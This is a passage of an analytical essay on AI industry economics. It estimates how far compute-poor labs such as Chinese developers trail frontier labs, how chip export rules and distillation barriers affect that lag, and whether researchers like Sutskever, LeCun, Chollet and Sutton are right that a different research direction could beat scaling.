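If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, roughly the long-run rate for pretraining, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 2.1 years behind. If it falls tenfold a year, Ho's more recent best guess, the lab is one year behind. If distillation saves the lab a further factor of three, its remaining disadvantage is 3.3-fold, and the lags drop to about 1.1 and 0.5 years.

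This calculation keeps the follower's compute constant, but budgets grow. If the follower's compute triples every year, 3*g* replaces *g* in the formula, and the follower catches up sooner. The table gives the lags in months.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Constant budget | Constant budget, with distillation | Tripling budget | Tripling budget, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 | 13 | 13 | 7 |
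| 10-fold | 12 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The calculation also assumes that both labs learn of new methods at the same time and that distillation saves the same amount at every level. It leaves out the time a follower needs to collect a new model's answers and train on them, so a lag much below four months would be hard to achieve by distillation.

### The measured lag

American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to December 2025, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also finds that in the first five months of 2026, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, however, eight points take nearly seven months, so the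 estimated lag depends on how one converts scores into time.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reported. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, may have cut the lag to three to five months, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models. The newsletter contrasts K3 with DeepSeek's R1, saying that DeepSeek caught up by switching quickly to a new kind of model, while Moonshot did so by scaling up known methods, data and tools.

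These lags fit the table's figures for a growing budget much better than most of its figures for a constant one. But the gap in compute can be larger than tenfold. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and scored five points below GPT-5, which took about 16 times as much. It scored only two points below Grok 4, which took about 120 times as much, though the compute estimates for both American models are speculative.

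An average also hides large differences between skills. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on tests of cyberattack ability, while top American models averaged 76.2%. The measured lag is also too short whenever the leader has had a model for months before releasing it, because the lag is counted from the release date.

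### A much faster estimate

The lag would be short, even if distillation saved no additional compute, if the compute needed to catch up falls as quickly as MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American research group that works on AI risk. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark index, the analysis identifies the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. A line fitted through those models shows how fast the compute needed for that score fell.

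The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60-fold. The author's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. One pair of models shows why the rate might be so high. Training Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and seven and a half months later a smaller Qwen3 model did better with an eleventh of the compute.

The rates for individual scores vary from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest rate is measured from Grok 3, which used far more compute than other models of its ability. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, though training had not become ten times as efficient in that week. However, leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 lowers the average only to 44-fold and doesn't change the median.

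Other objections are harder to answer. Many closed models have no reliable compute estimates, so the sample omits some early, efficient ones. Developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training text. Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, which is not included in training compute. Apart from the missing models, these problems probably make progress look faster than it was.

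A lab with a constant budget would take about ten months to make up a tenfold compute disadvantage if efficiency improved 16-fold a year, and about seven months if it improved 60-fold. These rates already include distillation, so subtracting it again would count it twice. The measured lag therefore fits either very fast efficiency gains by followers whose budgets barely grow, or slower gains by followers whose budgets are growing.

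### Why following is cheaper than leading

A leading lab pays to find out which ideas work, and a follower can skip some of the failed experiments. A follower that could copy every lesson would pay only for final training runs, which made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Real followers such as Z.ai and MiniMax still have much to find out for themselves.

A follower also benefits from falling chip prices, newer public data and a stronger model to learn from. But these savings apply to capabilities that someone else has already reached. A lab that catches up completely has nobody left to copy and has to pay a leader's costs. Mertens and colleagues likewise found that better methods explain how small models catch up, while compute explains most of the progress at the frontier.

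### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese labs could still rent them in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from such chips in overseas data centres. If Moonshot loses this overseas access entirely, it expects to take a year or more between major releases instead of six months, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

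OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder. The Business Times reports that this is partly why Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The chip rule could delay it further, into 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also lists DeepSeek among the affected labs. Both restrictions would delay models, though labs may also find it convenient to blame outsiders when models are late.

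The lag formula gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose Chinese labs' compute stays flat for a year while American labs' compute triples, so the gap grows from tenfold to thirtyfold. The table assumes that both groups' compute then triples each year, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of ten each year.

| Gap in compute | Lag with distillation | Lag without distillation |
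|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4 months | 8 months |
| 30-fold | 8 months | 12 months |

Either restriction doubles the lag, and both together triple it. If Chinese compute stood still for longer, the lag would keep growing.

Chinese labs can try to get more out of smaller models, smuggle chips, or wait for Chinese chipmakers to improve. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, the 750-billion-parameter model it released in November, match models three or four times as large. Money may not be the main obstacle, since TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* reports that DeepSeek has raised 105.5 billion yuan, roughly $15 billion. Even before the new rule, though, Ho thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years.

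The rule is also an unusually good test of how much compute matters, because it reduces the labs' resources for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. But if the lag grows during 2027, the cause could be the barriers to distillation rather than the loss of compute. Comparing Chinese labs that rented many chips abroad with those that rented few would help separate the two effects, since the barriers apply to both groups.

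## Labs that bet on a different research problem

The Chinese labs have mostly worked on the same problem as OpenAI and Anthropic, with fewer chips. A poorer lab could choose a different problem instead. If large language models lack something that general AI needs, the leaders are spending most of their compute on the wrong problem, and a small lab working on the right one could pass them. This is the strongest current argument that direction matters more than resources. It is compatible with the success of scaling. On this view, differences in compute explain the leading labs' ranking only because those labs all work on the same problem.

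Four prominent researchers argue along these lines, but they disagree about what is missing.

### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever helped create both AlexNet and GPT-3, so nobody can accuse him of underrating scale. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), whose only planned product is a safe AI far more capable than people. He explained his reasoning in November 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. It goes roughly like this:

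1. Models pass very hard tests and then fail at simple work. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and it introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model brings back the first.
2. Labs cause part of the problem when they choose training tasks. Pretraining used all the text available, but reinforcement learning needs tasks that staff invent, and they take inspiration from the tests they want to do well on. The model ends up like a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. A student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.
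3. The deeper cause is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but our distant ancestors did no algebra or programming. Since people also learn those from few examples, they probably have a better way of learning.
4. Scale won't fix this. Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many things, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies enlarged one recipe because it was a low-risk investment. Text is finite, and he doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. The field is therefore back in an age of research, "just with big computers".
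5. Research needs some compute, but not the most. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64, which he equates to about two of today's. In the 1990s good ideas lacked computers, whereas now there are more companies than ideas.

Sutskever wouldn't say what SSI is trying, but he discussed value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before its result is scored, and it learns nothing until then. A value function gives earlier feedback, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks people have a very robust value function, so a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without a teacher scoring every turn. But he said that a value function only makes learning faster, and that poor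 generalisation is the more basic problem.

Patel pressed Sutskever on SSI's funding, since it had raised $3 billion while OpenAI was spending an estimated $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that other companies spend much of the money they raise on serving users, and that they also need sales staff and product features. He added that they divide their research compute among many lines of work.

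Whether he is right depends on how much OpenAI spends on each new idea. If SSI spreads $3 billion over three years, it can spend $1 billion a year, which is 18% of OpenAI's $5.5 billion experiment budget. SSI could then outspend OpenAI on a new idea as long as OpenAI gave that idea less than 18% of the budget, which was plausible in 2025. But OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. If half of that goes to research, the threshold falls to 4%.

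Patel also asked how SSI would recognise the next Transformer among 50 ideas, since researchers came to trust the original only as it kept working at larger scales. This objection is harder to answer because the Transformer's advantage over the older design was far smaller at low compute, so a small lab might recognise a good idea but underestimate how good it is. Sutskever relies on what he calls "top-down belief", a conviction about how intelligence must work that keeps a researcher going when an experiment fails because of a bug. But Douglas Lenat had the same conviction about Cyc. Sutskever's examples are all successes, and nobody has counted the ideas that looked promising on two GPUs but later failed.

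### LeCun on models of the physical world

Yann LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. Fortune (2025) describes its goal as "world models", AI systems that understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan complex actions. In a statement quoted by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, AMI says its systems will predict "how actions lead to consequences" and plan accordingly.

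At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He has often given the arithmetic in talks. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each receives about 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because consecutive moments of video are nearly identical and children who are born blind become intelligent with far less data.

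His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns part of a video into a list of numbers that summarises it, and a second network predicts the summary of a missing part. Training compares the predicted summary with the actual one and ignores the individual pixels. This helps because nobody can predict where each leaf will go when wind blows through a tree, and a system that tries to will waste most of its capacity. The main difficulty is that the first network could give every video the same summary. The predictions would then always be correct but useless, so researchers need extra rules to prevent this.

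LeCun's former group at Meta showed in 2025 that this approach can work. They trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan for robot arms in two laboratories it had no data from, and the arms picked up and moved unfamiliar objects. The tasks were simple, but the model needed impressively little robot data.

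*追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese overview of the field, describes a 2024 experiment that supports LeCun's criticism. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. It gave sensible routes but did badly when they asked for detours, apparently because it had learned descriptions of journeys rather than a map. But a model trained only on directions is a poor proxy for one trained on most of the internet. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that "world model" has become a label for everything current systems lack. She adds that nobody knows what such a model must represent, or whether representing physical reality would produce general intelligence.

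### Chollet on learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, defined intelligence in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He argued against measuring skill itself, because a developer can make a system skilled with enough training data.

His ARC tests apply that definition. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same hidden rule, such as "reflect the shape and fill it in". The system must apply the rule to a new grid. People can usually work out the rule from two or three examples.

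Chollet left Google and co-founded Ndea in January 2025 to work on program synthesis. A synthesis system searches for a short program that reproduces the examples it is given, instead of adjusting billions of numbers. The search grows quickly with program length. With 50 possible operations, there are 50^6, or about 16 billion, programs of six steps. Ndea wants a neural network to guide the search. If the network can narrow each step to five likely operations, only 15,625 programs remain.

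In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published a model with 7 million parameters that scored 45% on the first ARC test, ahead of DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result indirectly supports the idea that method can matter more than size. But the model was trained for puzzles and can't do much else, so the result shows more about ARC than about general AI.

### Sutton on learning from experience

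Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" many people read as an argument for language models, said in a September 2025 podcast interview that they are a dead end. He argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say next, not what will happen next in the world. He also said that it has no real goal, so there is no standard for judging whether its actions were right, and that it doesn't learn from its mistakes while people use it. He expects methods that learn from experience to overtake language models, much as search overtook hand-written chess knowledge.

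In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs.

Sutton's own research is about agents that never stop learning. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, he and five colleagues showed that ordinary neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn. In one experiment, a network had to tell apart a new pair of image categories in each task. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the 2,000th, about as good as a network with no hidden layers. The team largely prevented the loss by continually resetting a few of the least useful units to random values. The experiments are careful evidence of a real gap, but the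 networks were small and the result doesn't show that the remedy leads to general AI.

### The AAAI survey

Many others shared these four's doubts, at least in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report it published that March. Of those who answered, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. About two-thirds of the participants worked at universities and about a fifth at companies, and just over half were in North America.

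The result is good evidence that scepticism was normal among academic researchers, but not that the sceptics were right. People chose whether to take part, and university researchers rarely get to work with the largest models. The wording was also loose enough that someone who considered large-scale reinforcement learning a new approach could have answered "unlikely" and still expected OpenAI to succeed. Reasoning models were six months old at the time.

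### Mathematics in 2026

Events that year then went strongly against the critics. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Other AI proofs followed in quick succession, some from Google.

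This refutes at least one of LeCun's arguments. In 2023 he argued that language models were doomed because their errors accumulate. If each token has a chance *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. By the same formula, a system would need an error rate of about one in 110,000 lines to have an even chance of writing 76,000 lines correctly. The formula assumes that a model can't notice and repair its mistakes, but current models routinely do so, with help from tools such as Lean.

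LeCun had also said in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots could answer questions about this correctly. The two failures don't show that text is enough for a robot, but they do count against his judgement of where the limits are.

The result is less clear for Sutskever. Mathematics is the ideal subject for his over-practised student, because a computer can check the answers and labs can generate unlimited practice problems, so a model could succeed there and still generalise poorly elsewhere. But proving an open conjecture takes more than memorising old proofs, and current methods have gone a good deal further than Sutskever suggested when he predicted they would "go some distance and then peter out". He also forecast a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20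 years, or between 2030 and 2045, and it is too early to judge that forecast.

Sutton deserves some credit, because training against a proof checker is learning from experience in much the way he recommends. But he also said that a language model was a poor starting point for such learning, and so far every leading lab has successfully started from one.

### Pretraining and the limits of text

In a December 2024 talk, Sutskever said that pretraining "as we know it" would "unquestionably end", because there is only one internet. But the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall much faster in early 2026. If he meant that progress in pretraining would soon slow, he was wrong. He could reply that labs changed how they pretrain models, for example by using artificial text, and he had mentioned "souped-up" pretraining as a possibility. But that reply defends the prediction mainly by making it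 hard to test.

His doubt about a hundredfold increase in scale remains untested. Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take 3.3 years, until early 2029.

### ARC scores

Chollet's tests have fallen faster each time.

| Test | Launched | Best AI score near launch | Later score | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 20% | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) | 5 years |
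| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 84.6% (Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 6 months |

The first result in the table came partly from brute force. With 172 times less compute, o3 scored 75.7%. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to beat that way, because the score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who are new to the game. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets a quarter of the credit for it.

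GPT-6 Astra's score on Chollet's test rose to 99.9% once the software preserved the model's reasoning, so most of its remaining difficulty came from forgetting. The improvement required no new method of learning. The test worked as Chollet designed it to, and a scaled-up language model passed it. This result is the best evidence against the view that language models can't pick up unfamiliar skills quickly.

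### Learning from few examples

Still, the ARC result measures how quickly a trained model adapts, not how much training it needed. People still learn from far less data. In the BabyLM contest, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has heard. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on roughly 180,000 times that number of tokens. The contest has produced more efficient training methods, but no model close to a 13-year-old in ability. In this sense, Sutskever's central claim is well supported.

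A lab with enough text and chips can tolerate a wasteful learning method, as every frontier lab has done. Slow learning becomes an obstacle where examples are scarce or expensive, such as in a new scientific field, a job that only one company does, or physical work. Nobody has yet run a good public test of whether a model can spend six months in an unfamiliar job, learn from ordinary corrections and keep what it learned.

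### What the labs have raised and built

SSI has the most money of the new labs and has shown the least. Alphabet and Nvidia had invested by April 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a further investment that would let SSI increase its compute tenfold, after what it called "rare access" to the lab's research. Neither Nvidia nor SSI gave the amount. According to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), SSI then had no product or revenue and was valued at $32 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts Nvidia's share at about $5 billion, the total raised at $7 billion and the staff at more than 50. Those sums don't quite match the $3 billion Sutskever mentioned earlier, so at least one of them is approximate.

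机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) noted in late August that SSI had published no research in two years. By then an investor had said that the lab's first model would come out that month, and SSI was rumoured to have a way to update a model's parameters as it reads. This would be a real advance if it worked, because ordinary models keep new information only in a temporary text window. The rumours came mostly from investors and people who hadn't identified the model. By mid-November, no SSI model had taken the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

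Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Nvidia and Samsung were among the investors. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes papers from late May by researchers around LeCun that support the JEPA training target but also find that current models remain brittle. In September, one of AMI's vice-presidents said the company was still in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

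Chollet and Sutton have worked with less money. Chollet's Ndea announced neither a product nor a funding total when it launched. Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, joined Keen Technologies, which the game programmer John Carmack founded in 2022 with $20 million. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised far more, about $1.1 billion in April 2026, to build systems that learn from experience.

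Investors have put several billion dollars into other research directions, enough to have paid for GPT-3 hundreds of times over. Critics can no longer say that nobody will fund the alternatives, though they can still point out that most of the money arrived less than a year ago.

### Results that would vindicate them

Each critic needs a different result.

| Researcher | What is missing | Result that would support the claim |
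|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Generalisation | A model learns an unfamiliar job from ordinary feedback and keeps the skill, after training on far less data than its rivals |
| LeCun | A model of the physical world | A robot plans new physical tasks after a few hours of practice, where language-based systems with more compute fail |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | A synthesis system matches the best models on new ARC games at a tiny fraction of their compute |
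| Sutton | Learning from experience | An agent that starts without human text keeps improving until it beats language models at useful work |

If SSI takes the record after its tenfold increase in compute, people will argue about whether the idea or the hardware was responsible. A small-scale result that outsiders can repeat on equal budgets would be much better evidence than a top ranking that research direction matters.

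Rich labs could probably copy a smaller lab's breakthrough. If a small lab has a twentieth of a rival's compute but a method 100 times as efficient, its effective compute is five times the rival's. Once the rival adopts the method, the small lab is back at a twentieth. Its lead lasts only until the method is copied, and other labs copied reasoning models within months. Sutskever also expects rivals to try. He told Patel that they wouldn't know how a breakthrough worked, but they would learn that "something different is possible" and try to work it out.

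Secrecy might slow rich companies down, but they have other ways to gain access to a lab's work. Alphabet already owns part of SSI. Meta tried to buy the whole lab, and when Sutskever refused, it hired his co-founder Daniel Gross.

A company whose model keeps learning might be harder to catch up with. Patel suggested that if copies of one model learned every job in the economy and pooled what they learned, the first company to have it could pull ahead of everyone else. Rivals could copy the method but would lack the experience. Sutskever thinks companies would specialise instead, because few would want to repeat learning that a competitor had already done. He admitted that Patel's argument was valid and that his own view was an intuition.
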